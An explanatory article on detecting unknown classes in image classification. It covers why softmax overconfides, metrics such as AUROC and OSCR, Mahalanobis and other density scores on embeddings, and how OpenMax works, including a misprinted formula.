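# Density estimation on deep image embeddings for detecting unknown classes, and normalising flows combined with classifiers

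## What is an unknown class, and how is a detector for it judged?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a list of classes fixed before training, called the known classes. An unknown class is one that is not on the list but appears in images the classifier receives once it is in use. One way to detect such images is density estimation on embeddings, which are a neural network's internal descriptions of images. This method models where the embeddings of known classes lie and rejects an image whose embedding falls where they are rare. The model can be a normalising flow, a type of neural network that can compute the density at any point. An ordinary classifier runs alongside it and must still name the known classes correctly.

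*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A diagnostic tool learns to recognise five skin conditions. When a patient has a sixth, the tool picks one of the five, because it has no other output.

### Why softmax always names a known class

Most image classifiers work in the same few steps. An encoder, which makes up the bulk of the network, turns the image into a vector of perhaps 512 or 2,048 numbers, the embedding. A final layer multiplies the embedding by a set of weights for each class and so produces one raw score per class, the logit. Softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

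probability of class c = exp(z_c) ÷ (sum of exp(z_k) over all known classes k)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a picture gets logits of 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives cat a probability of 148.4 ÷ 152.1, or 97.6%. A second picture with logits of −3, −7 and −8 also gets 97.6% for cat, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these are the same for both pictures. The second picture's low scores could suggest that it belongs to none of the three classes, but softmax discards that information. Dividing by the sum makes the three probabilities add up to one, so no probability is left for a class that is not on the list.

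An obvious fix is to reject a picture if its highest probability is below a threshold, but this misses the unknown inputs that get a high probability for one class, as they often do. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and then fed it characters from the Devanagari script. Most of the characters got a high probability for some digit. When the threshold was strict enough to accept only 1% of the characters, the network accepted and correctly labelled just 7.8% of the real digits. Accepting 10% of the characters raised that figure to 90%. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, cite earlier work in which digit classifiers frequently gave more than 90% confidence even to random noise.

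This happens because a classifier learns the boundaries between known classes but not where those classes end, so each class gets a region that stretches outwards without limit. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a flat boundary between bicycles and airplanes. Confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so a strange object far out on the airplane side is classified as an airplane with high confidence, although it resembles no airplane in the training data. Another survey, *Learning and the Unknown*, notes that "uncertain is not unknown". A blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog is uncertain, but it belongs to a known class. The Devanagari characters belonged to unknown classes, yet the classifier was confident about most of them.

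In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues defined a measure of this hazard called open space risk. Open space is everything far from the training examples. The risk for a class is the volume of open space assigned to that class, divided by the total volume assigned to it. For the airplane side of a flat boundary, this ratio is close to one. A classifier could reduce the risk to zero by rejecting every input, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise a weighted combination of open space risk and training error. A density threshold is a natural way to lower the risk because it ends each class's region where training examples become sparse. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax (2016), which adds an estimated probability of "unknown" to a network's output, also bounds the risk.

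Low open space risk makes a detector safe only if unknown classes land far from the known ones. If the encoder puts an unknown class on top of a known class, the mistake happens in a region full of training examples, and no later processing can undo it. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about every method that works on finished embeddings, which includes density models.

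### Three tasks with different outputs

In open-set recognition, a system either assigns an input to a known class or labels it "unknown". With six known classes, it has seven possible outputs, and it must tell the known classes apart as well as detect unknown ones. In novelty detection, the system decides only whether the input belongs to a new class. It needs no labels for the known images, even if the training data had them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the system decides whether the input comes from the training distribution. In principle, a known object in an unfamiliar style, such as a sketch of a cat, also counts as out-of-distribution, but most work in the field concentrates on new classes.

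In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat OOD detection and open-set recognition as the same problem when the task is classification. They want an OOD detector to preserve accuracy on the known classes, but they exempt density-based methods from having to classify. That exemption matters here because a density model can achieve excellent detection results without labelling any images. Yang and colleagues also note that open-set recognition discourages training on extra data from outside the known classes, while many OOD methods train on sample outliers.

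Large pretrained models make it harder to define an unknown class. CLIP was trained on a vast number of captioned images, which probably include most everyday objects. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an unknown for CLIP as an image that fits none of the class names the user supplies. Any other encoder pretrained on a large dataset may also have learned features for the classes that a test treats as unknown. To rule this out, van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch.

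### Near and far unknowns

For a network that identifies dog breeds, a breed missing from its training set is a near unknown, while a photograph of a house number is a far one. Masana and colleagues call the near case novelty and the far case anomaly. They expect anomalies to be easier to detect, and they usually are. Bahavan and colleagues tested an ordinary softmax classifier on car models, sorting the unknown models into easy and hard groups by their similarity to the known ones. Its AUROC (the chance that a random known image scores as more familiar than a random unknown one) was 87.5% for the easy group and 79.5% for the hard group. On bird species the figures were 73.2% and 68.4%.

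How different an input looks to a person is only a rough guide to how confident a network will be about it. In an experiment by Masana and colleagues, a softmax network trained on the digits 2, 6 and 7 gave suitably low confidence to photographed house numbers. Its confidence was higher for photographs of animals and vehicles, higher still for pure noise, which ought to be the farthest from the known digits, and highest for unseen digits.

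### Two ways to build a test

Researchers have to simulate unknown classes. They either split a single dataset, training on some classes and holding back the rest for the test, or train on one dataset and take the unknown classes from a second. The same datasets recur throughout the literature. Most of the dataset sizes below come from *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023).

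| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits |
| SVHN | about 99,000 small colour crops of house numbers from street photographs |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format and size, with 100 classes |
| ImageNet | a large photograph collection, usually with 1,000 classes |
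| TinyImageNet | 200 of ImageNet's classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels |
| CUB | about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species |
| Textures | close-up photographs of surfaces and patterns |
| iNaturalist | photographs of wild plants and animals |

The standard split takes six of CIFAR-10's ten classes as known and four as unknown. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) draws the classes at random and averages results over five draws. Averaging is necessary because the difficulty of the test depends on which classes are drawn. If cars are known, for example, unknown trucks are much closer to a known class than unknown frogs are. Harder variants train on four CIFAR-10 classes and take 10 unknown classes (CIFAR+10) or 50 (CIFAR+50) from CIFAR-100, or train on 20 TinyImageNet classes and hold out 180.

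Zhang and colleagues describe how open a test is with a single number:

openness = 1 − √(known classes ÷ all classes in the test)

Six known classes out of ten give an openness of 1 − √0.6, or 22.54%. CIFAR+50, with four out of 54, reaches 72.78%. Papers don't all use the same formula, so their openness values may not be comparable. *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication* (2025), a paper on recognising drones, changes the fraction under the root to twice the number of known classes divided by the sum of known classes and test classes, which gives 13.4% for the six-of-ten split. Both formulas only count classes, so four unknown classes that resemble the known ones give the same value as four that are very different.

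The two-dataset design commonly pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN or, for larger images, ImageNet with Textures or iNaturalist. Yang and colleagues warn that the two datasets must not share classes. They also differ in cropping, sharpness and background, so a detector may pick up those differences instead of the new class. Miyai and colleagues add that the unknowns in the common ImageNet pairings are semantically far from the known classes, and that recent work splits ImageNet itself into known and unknown classes for a harder test. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared CIFAR splits with ImageNet splits and found that, for methods that train on sample unknowns, success on the small images did not predict success on the large ones.

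### What the metrics measure

Every detector discussed here gives each image a score, and a user sets a threshold. The system labels images that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. AUROC measures how well the scores separate known from unknown images across all thresholds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better.

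Both use only the score, and an invented example with ten images shows what this leaves out. The known classes are cat, dog and horse, and the score is a log density.

| Image | True class | Classifier's label | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | −10 |
| 2 | dog | cat | −12 |
| 3 | horse | dog | −13 |
| 4 | cat | dog | −15 |
| 5 | dog | dog | −18 |
| 6 | fox (unknown) | dog | −22 |
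| 7 | horse | cat | −24 |
| 8 | car (unknown) | horse | −30 |
| 9 | house number (unknown) | cat | −35 |
| 10 | brick wall (unknown) | dog | −41 |

Six known and four unknown images make 24 pairs. The known image scores higher in every pair but one, where the horse in row 7 scores lower than the fox. AUROC is therefore 23 ÷ 24, or 0.96, which would be a good result in most papers. Accepting at least 95% of six known images means accepting all six, and a threshold low enough to do that also accepts the fox, so FPR95 is 25%. Yet the classifier labels only two of the six known images correctly, so its closed-set accuracy, meaning accuracy on known classes when it cannot reject anything, is 33%. A perfect classifier with the same density scores would have the same AUROC and FPR95.

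The F-measure takes labels into account. For each class, precision is the share of images given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images that are given the label. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. The usual open-set version, macro-F1, treats "unknown" as one more class and averages over all classes. In the example, a threshold of −20 rejects the four unknown images and one horse. Average precision is then 0.41, average recall is 0.50, and macro-F1 is 0.45, which is a much fairer measure than 0.96. However, macro-F1 depends on the chosen threshold and on how many unknown images the tester included, since each one accepted as known lowers the precision of a known class.

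Dhamija and colleagues designed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) to keep the two groups apart. At each threshold, it plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. Papers often report the area under this curve, which cannot exceed closed-set accuracy. In the example, the area is 0.33. With a perfect classifier it would be 0.96, the same as AUROC. Even then, a threshold of −20 would reject one of the six known images, a horse, even though it was labelled correctly.

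Published results contain milder versions of the same gap. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC tend to rise together across methods, but Sun and Dong list many exceptions. On CUB, the flow-and-classifier system of Zhang and colleagues has nearly the same AUROC as a well-trained ordinary classifier (0.824 against 0.821), but lower accuracy on known birds (68.3% against 86.2%) and a smaller OSCR area (0.613 against 0.752). The two used different encoders, so the flow may not be the cause of these differences.

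The area under a curve combines results from all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. *GHOST* (2025), which fits a Gaussian density to each known class's embeddings, raises this objection to the area under the OSCR curve. Its own method illustrates the problem. When van den Bergh and colleagues tested it on CIFAR+10, it beat plain softmax on both AUROC (95.1% to 93.7%) and OSCR area (93.0% to 92.2%). But at the threshold that accepts only 1% of unknown images, it accepted and correctly labelled 28% of the known ones, compared with 64% for softmax.

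## How can a density model fitted to embeddings flag an unknown class?

Adding a density model to a finished classifier takes four steps.

1. Pass all the training images through the frozen encoder, whose weights no longer change, and store their embeddings.
2. Fit a probability density p(z) to the stored embeddings z.
3. Pass a new image through the same encoder and compute log p(z), its density score.
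4. Reject the image if the score falls below a threshold. Otherwise, output the classifier's label.

The threshold can come from known images alone, for example the value that 95% of held-out known images exceed.

The density model cannot change the classifier's labels. Each label is the class with the largest logit, and the logits depend only on the encoder and the final layer, which the four steps leave unchanged. Closed-set accuracy therefore stays the same, although step 4 may reject some correctly labelled known images.

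### One Gaussian per class

The simplest useful density is a Gaussian. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the degree to which each pair of coordinates varies together. In D dimensions its log density is

log p(z) = −½ [ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + log det Σ + D log 2π ]

The first term in the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the mean relative to the spread in each direction. Suppose the fitted density is a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but known embeddings often lie that far away horizontally and almost never vertically. The points' squared Mahalanobis distances are 2² ÷ 4 = 1 and 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16. The other terms are the same for both points, so the log densities differ by half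 of 15, or 7.5, and the density at (2, 0) is about 1,800 times as high.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector for any trained softmax classifier. They compute a mean μ_c for each class and a single covariance Σ for all of them, by averaging (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over every training image, with μ_c the mean of that image's class. The score is

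M(z) = − min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The classes share Σ, so log det Σ is constant, and ranking images by M is the same as ranking them by log density under the nearest class.

The Mahalanobis method assumes Gaussian classes because they lead to an ordinary softmax classifier. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the log density of an embedding z under each class contains the shared term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, plus a part that is linear in z and differs between classes. Softmax cancels the shared term, leaving exactly the form of an ordinary final layer. The cancelled term holds much of the information about whether an embedding is far from every class, and the Mahalanobis score includes it.

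Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as softmax. This is good evidence that the means and covariance separate the known classes, but much weaker evidence about the density in the tails, where a detector has to work. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested their embeddings for normality, and the classes failed the test.

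The score still outperformed the highest softmax probability. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and SVHN as the unknown ones, its FPR95 was 45.5%, against 67.5% for the softmax score. Changing each input image slightly to raise its score and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers together cut the FPR95 to 3.6%. Setting the weights requires extra validation examples, and most later work uses only the embedding that enters the final layer.

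### Covariance in hundreds of dimensions

A covariance matrix for D-dimensional embeddings has D(D + 1) ÷ 2 distinct entries, which is 131,328 for D = 512. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Subtracting the class mean leaves 500 embeddings that span at most 499 dimensions, so a covariance estimated from one class has zero variance in at least 13 directions and its inverse, Σ⁻¹, does not exist.

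With slightly more images, the inverse covariance exists but is unreliable. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 0.04 but the estimate is 0.01. An ordinary deviation of 0.2 then adds 4 to the squared distance instead of 1. Errors like this in hundreds of directions can push new images of a known class far from their own mean. Sharing one covariance across classes avoids most of these errors, since all 50,000 training images contribute to a single matrix, but it assumes that every class has the same shape.

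A Gaussian mixture with class-specific covariances drops that assumption:

p(z) = sum over classes c of π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c, and N is the Gaussian density. The term log det Σ_c now differs between classes, so it has to stay in the score. Without it, almost any embedding would score as close to a class with a wide spread. Mixtures of this kind have worked on small datasets when the encoder's training was adapted to them, as in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), nobody had yet made them work as an add-on to ready-made ImageNet encoders.

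A milder repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ) Σ + λ s I, where s is the average variance

In the two-dimensional example, s is 2.125. With λ = 0.2, the variances become 3.625 and 0.625, and the squared distances of the two points change from 1 and 16 to 1.1 and 6.4. Shrinkage preserves the ranking of the points but limits how much a small variance can inflate the distance. Ledoit and Wolf's estimator computes λ from the data, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies it to the embeddings of detected objects. Shrinkage helps most clearly when data are scarce. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), it did best with five or ten examples per class, although the examples were sentences, not images.

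*ReMaD* (2026) goes further and drops the directions with the smallest variances, on the grounds that dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. This risks dropping a direction needed for detection. In the two-dimensional example, only the low-variance direction exposes the point (0, 2). Outliers among the training embeddings cause a different problem. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows that a few of them can stretch the covariance towards unknown images, which brings those images closer in Mahalanobis distance.

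### Subtracting a background density

A shared covariance can still miss unknown classes that resemble the known ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why using a network with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown. The unknown images were farther from the class means than the known ones only in the roughly 120 directions with the largest variances. In the other directions, the distances were about equal. The Mahalanobis distance adds up every direction, so the uninformative ones obscured the difference.

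Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis score. It fits a second Gaussian to all the training embeddings together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the squared distance MD₀ under this background model from the squared distance MD_c to each class:

relative score = − min over classes c of [ MD_c(z) − MD₀(z) ]

Up to constants, this is a log likelihood ratio between the best class and the background. An invented example shows what the subtraction does. Two equally large classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. The combined data have mean (0, 0), with variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically.

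| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4), straight above one class | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 40), far above the same class | 1,600 | 1,600.9 | −0.9 |

The plain score ranks (3, 4) as more suspicious than (0, 0). The relative score reverses the order because the classes do not differ in the vertical direction, so that direction cancels out. The reversal is right if (0, 0) is a new class and (3, 4) is an oddly lit photograph of an old one. But the relative score is unaffected by any deviation in a direction that does not separate the known classes, however large, as the third row shows.

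Experimental results are consistent with this account. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, the relative score raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, only slightly above the 80.1% achieved by the highest softmax probability. With a pretrained vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned on the known classes, the relative score raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning, the plain score did better, reaching 94.4% against 93.1% for the relative score. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, leaving the relative score little to correct.

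The relative score can improve detection on a near set but worsen it on average across several sets. With a ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested, it cut FPR95 from 69.9% to 58.2% on NINCO, a near set cleaned of images from ImageNet's own classes. Averaged over NINCO and four other sets, some of them much farther from ImageNet, it raised FPR95 from 49.5% to 62.5%.

### Normalising the length of embeddings

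The Mahalanobis score does very well on some encoders and badly on others that classify equally well. Müller and Hein traced much of this difference to the lengths of the embeddings. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian have about the same length, close to √(trace of Σ + ‖μ‖²). On the encoders where the score does badly, embedding lengths vary far more than this, both between classes and within them.

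When embedding lengths vary, classes with long embeddings inflate the shared covariance, so short embeddings count as fairly close to every class. On one encoder with this variation, a SwinV2 transformer, unknown images with short embeddings regularly passed as known. This also explains why the Mahalanobis score failed to flag blank, single-colour images in earlier tests. Such images barely activate the network, so their embeddings are short.

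Mahalanobis++ divides every embedding by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to the embedding of each new image. Across 44 ImageNet encoders and five sets of unknown images, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements on 41 of the encoders. On the SwinV2 encoder, FPR95 fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Before normalisation, that encoder also accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, and after normalisation it did so in none of them.

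Two of the three encoders that got worse with normalisation are vision transformers whose embedding lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. FPR95 on one of them rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Normalisation therefore helps where the Gaussian assumption is badly wrong but slightly worsens detection where it is roughly right, which is good evidence that it works by correcting departures from that assumption.

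Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make the correction adjustable. They divide each embedding by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 gives every embedding the same length. They choose β from the geometry of the known embeddings alone, which typically works better than a fixed normalisation. They also find that the performance of Mahalanobis scores depends substantially on the encoder's pretraining data and fine-tuning, so results from one encoder don't reliably predict results from another.

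### Letting each class have its own shape

Normalisation makes class covariances more alike, but not necessarily alike enough to share one matrix. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes pair by pair, without normalising lengths, and found larger differences than sampling error alone would produce. Their solution gives each class its own covariance but uses a prior to pull it towards the average, with the strength of the pull determined by the data. The result can range from a shared covariance, when the pull is very strong, to independent estimates, when it is very weak.

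The framework is a Dirichlet-process mixture, a mixture model with no fixed number of clusters, which always reserves some probability for a cluster it has not yet met. The known classes are the existing clusters. For a new embedding z,

probability of known class c ∝ N_c × p(z | training embeddings of class c)

probability of a new class ∝ α × p(z)

N_c is the number of training images in the class. The density p(z) is an average over all the classes that the prior allows, and the constant α works much like a threshold. Linderman and colleagues prove that the resulting score closely tracks the relative Mahalanobis score when the classes share a covariance, each class has many images and the class means are far apart. The mixture's p(z) has the same role as Ren and colleagues' background Gaussian.

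Three versions of the model use class-specific covariances. The full version estimates every entry of each covariance matrix. The diagonal version estimates only the variances. The coupled diagonal version adds one scale factor per class, because a class with above-average variance in one direction tends to have it in nearly all directions. The tests used 512-dimensional embeddings for CIFAR and 768-dimensional ones for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent. Its last column gives each model's accuracy when it also labels the known images itself.

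| Model | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 85.4 | 90.2 | 79.0 | 92.6 | 80.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 80.4 |
| Full covariances | 90.6 | 93.5 | 70.7 | 86.3 | 76.8 |
| Diagonal | 89.1 | 90.9 | 80.6 | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Coupled diagonal | 88.3 | 90.7 | 81.0 | 90.7 | 76.5 |

Full covariances perform best on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and worst on ImageNet, which has about 1,300 per class and more dimensions. Even with the prior, the full-covariance version overfits on ImageNet, and its detection stops improving beyond about 128 dimensions. The coupled diagonal version beats the relative score by one point on near unknowns but trails it by nearly two on far ones. None of the three versions beats the relative score on CIFAR-100.

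These gains are small for such a complex method. The case for it is stronger when each class has very few images. In simulations with ten two-dimensional classes of 20 points each, it clearly beat separate covariances estimated without a prior, and the advantage shrank as the number of points grew. A system can avoid the loss of accuracy shown in the last column by taking its labels from the original classifier and using the mixture only to reject inputs.

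### Kernel densities and nearest neighbours

Two older methods do without Gaussian classes altogether. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump K on each of the n training embeddings and averages them:

p(z) = (1/n) × sum over i of K(z − z_i)

If the bump is too narrow, only near-copies of training images get a high density, and if it is too wide, the estimate spreads density into regions with no known images. Accuracy also falls as the number of dimensions grows. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, avoid this problem by estimating a separate one-dimensional density for each channel of the network, using 5,000 training images. They then combine the channels with a logistic regression trained on perturbed training images as stand-ins for unknown ones.

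Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, used kernels in the full 4,096-dimensional space, with encoders trained for that purpose. Half the classes in each dataset were unknown. One of their scores divides the kernel sum of the highest-scoring class by the sum over all classes. Like softmax, this ratio can be high for an embedding far from all the training embeddings. The distance to the nearest training embedding gave a higher AUROC on all three datasets, including 90.3% against 89.0% on car models and 79.6% against 78.4% on birds.

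That distance is itself a density estimate. If r is the distance from z to its k-th nearest training embedding, a ball of radius r around z holds k of the n embeddings, so

p(z) ≈ k ÷ (n × volume of the ball)

The ball's volume grows with r, so a large distance means a low density. The estimate assumes that the density is roughly constant within the ball. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also requires the encoder to place images of the same class close together and apart from other classes.

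Sun and colleagues made this a standard detector. They normalise all embeddings to the same length and score each new image by −r, where r is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. They use k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. Without normalisation, FPR95 on one ImageNet encoder was 61 percentage points higher. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ordinary training, FPR95 was 54.7%, against 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score, a gap they attributed to the latter's Gaussian assumption.

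Müller and Hein's larger comparison does not support such a general conclusion. Across their 44 encoders, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 48.9%, worse than the plain Mahalanobis score (42.5%) and much worse than the normalised one (34.9%). A flexible density estimate does not guarantee better detection, and the choice of encoder can reverse the ranking of the scores.

The models also differ greatly in what they must store. The figures below are for 768-dimensional embeddings of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, roughly the size of ImageNet.

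| Model | Main assumption | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians with shared covariance | all classes are Gaussian with the same shape | 1.1 million |
| The same plus a background Gaussian | unknown classes differ where known classes differ | 1.4 million |
| Gaussians with diagonal covariances | coordinates do not correlate within a class | 1.5 million |
| Gaussians with full covariances | each class has enough images to show its shape | 296 million |
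| Kernel density or nearest neighbours | density changes little over short distances | 983 million |

Storing fewer embeddings may not make detection worse. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training set and reduced k to match, FPR95 was 54.3%, as good as with the full set.

A Dirichlet-process mixture can compress the stored set more systematically. Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025) did this for medical scans in *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, aiming to mark diseased tissue rather than recognise new classes. They embedded small patches of healthy scans with DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. They then fitted the mixture without class labels, starting with 500 Gaussian components with diagonal covariances. Unneeded components faded out during fitting, leaving 120 to 150.

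On brain scans, a detector that stored every healthy patch reached an AUROC of 97.7%, using 33.1 GB of memory and 422 milliseconds per scan. The mixture reached 96.2% with 1.6 GB and 39 milliseconds when it scored each patch by the angle between the patch's embedding and the nearest component mean, ignoring the component's variances. Scoring patches by their likelihood under the best-fitting component gave 95.5% on normalised embeddings and 92.9% on unnormalised ones.

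## How does OpenMax turn distance from known classes into a probability of "unknown"?

OpenMax changes the class scores, whereas the density models above leave the classifier's labels alone and reject images in a separate step. It lowers the logit of a class if the new image lies far from that class's training images, and adds the amount removed to an extra output for "unknown". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced it as a replacement for the softmax step of a trained network, so the network needs no retraining.

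Bendale and Boult measure distances between vectors of logits, which they call activation vectors, not between embeddings. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each vector has 1,000 entries. They argue that the whole pattern of logits is informative. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish, but not those of birds or baseballs. This pattern can help detect fooling images, which are synthetic pictures that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to some class with near certainty. Making such a picture drives up one logit without reproducing the pattern of related classes, so its vector is usually far from the typical vector of that class.

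### Fitting a curve to the largest distances

The first of OpenMax's two algorithms runs once, after training. For each known class j, it does the following.

1. Collect the logit vectors of the training images of class j that the network labels correctly.
2. Average them to get the class's mean activation vector, μ_j.
3. Compute the distance from each collected vector to μ_j.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

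Bendale and Boult's released code, *OSDN*, uses an example ImageNet class with 1,300 training images, of which the network labels 1,224 correctly. The 20 largest distances come from the outermost 1.6% of those 1,224 images.

The choice of a Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its cumulative probability at distance d is

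F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j) ÷ λ_j)^κ_j) for d above τ_j, and 0 otherwise

Here τ_j sets where the curve starts, λ_j its scale and κ_j its shape. With τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 2, distances of 10, 12 and 13 give probabilities of 0, 0.63 and 0.89. OpenMax treats F_j(d) as the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for class j.

OpenMax models only the tail of the distances, not a full density. It does not capture how training images are spread inside a class or, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the directions in which they vary most. It does adapt to differences in overall spread between classes, because each class has its own curve.

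The distance is a weighted combination of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In further tests, Bendale and Boult found that either distance alone did almost as well. But cosine distance alone has a theoretical flaw, because a vector that points the same way as the class mean but is ten times as long has a cosine distance of zero from it.

### Moving activation to the "unknown" entry

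The second algorithm runs on every new image. It ranks the classes by their logits and revises the top α of them. For the class in rank i, with logit v and distance d from the class mean, the calculation is

rank weight r_i = (α + 1 − i) ÷ α

ω = 1 − r_i × F(d)

revised logit = ω × v

OpenMax adds up the amounts removed from the revised classes, (1 − ω) × v for each, to get the "unknown" entry. It then applies softmax to all the entries, including the new one. An invented example with three classes and α = 2 shows the steps.

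| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8 | 4 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | none |
| Weibull probability F | 0.9 | 0.5 | not used | |
| Rank weight | 1 | 0.5 | not used | |
| ω | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1 | |
| Revised logit | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 8.2 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.06% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 99.3% |

The unknown entry is 0.9 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.2, and the four revised entries still add up to 13, the sum of the original logits. Softmax alone would have assigned this image to class A with 98% confidence.

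Now suppose the image is a typical member of class A, with Weibull probabilities of 0 for A and 1 for B. The revised logits are 8, 2 and 1, the unknown entry is 2, and A keeps 99.4% of the probability. OpenMax uses rank weights to handle images like this one, because members of A are expected to look different from members of B, so distance from B is weak evidence that the image is unknown.

OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability falls below a threshold ε. Bendale and Boult kept this threshold because an image from an unknown class closely related to a known one can have a vector near the known class's mean but low logits overall.

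The method therefore has three settings: the number of distances in the tail, α and ε. Bendale and Boult propose choosing them by a grid search over training images and a sample of images from unknown classes, so OpenMax needs some unknown images for tuning, though not for training. On ImageNet, α = 10 worked best. Lower values reduced the F-measure, and higher ones changed almost nothing because the remaining logits were too small to matter. A tail of more than 20 distances rejected more unknown and fooling images, but also more known ones.

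### A misprint and two conventions

The formula printed in the 2016 paper differs from the one above in two places. The paper's text describes using the Weibull cumulative probability, but the formula contains only the exponential, which is one minus that probability. In the example, this replaces 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.1 and 0.5. The revised logits become 7.2, 3 and 1, the unknown entry becomes 1.8, and class A keeps 98% of the probability. An image farther from its class would then keep more of that class's logit, so the exponential must be a mistake.

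Later papers repeat the mistake. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) writes "WeibullCDF" in one line of its formula and the bare exponential in the next. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) also prints the exponential. The documentation of *MeROS* (Sfeila, 2024), a software package based on OpenMax, warns of apparent errors in the algorithm and explains why a high cumulative probability should reduce the logit.

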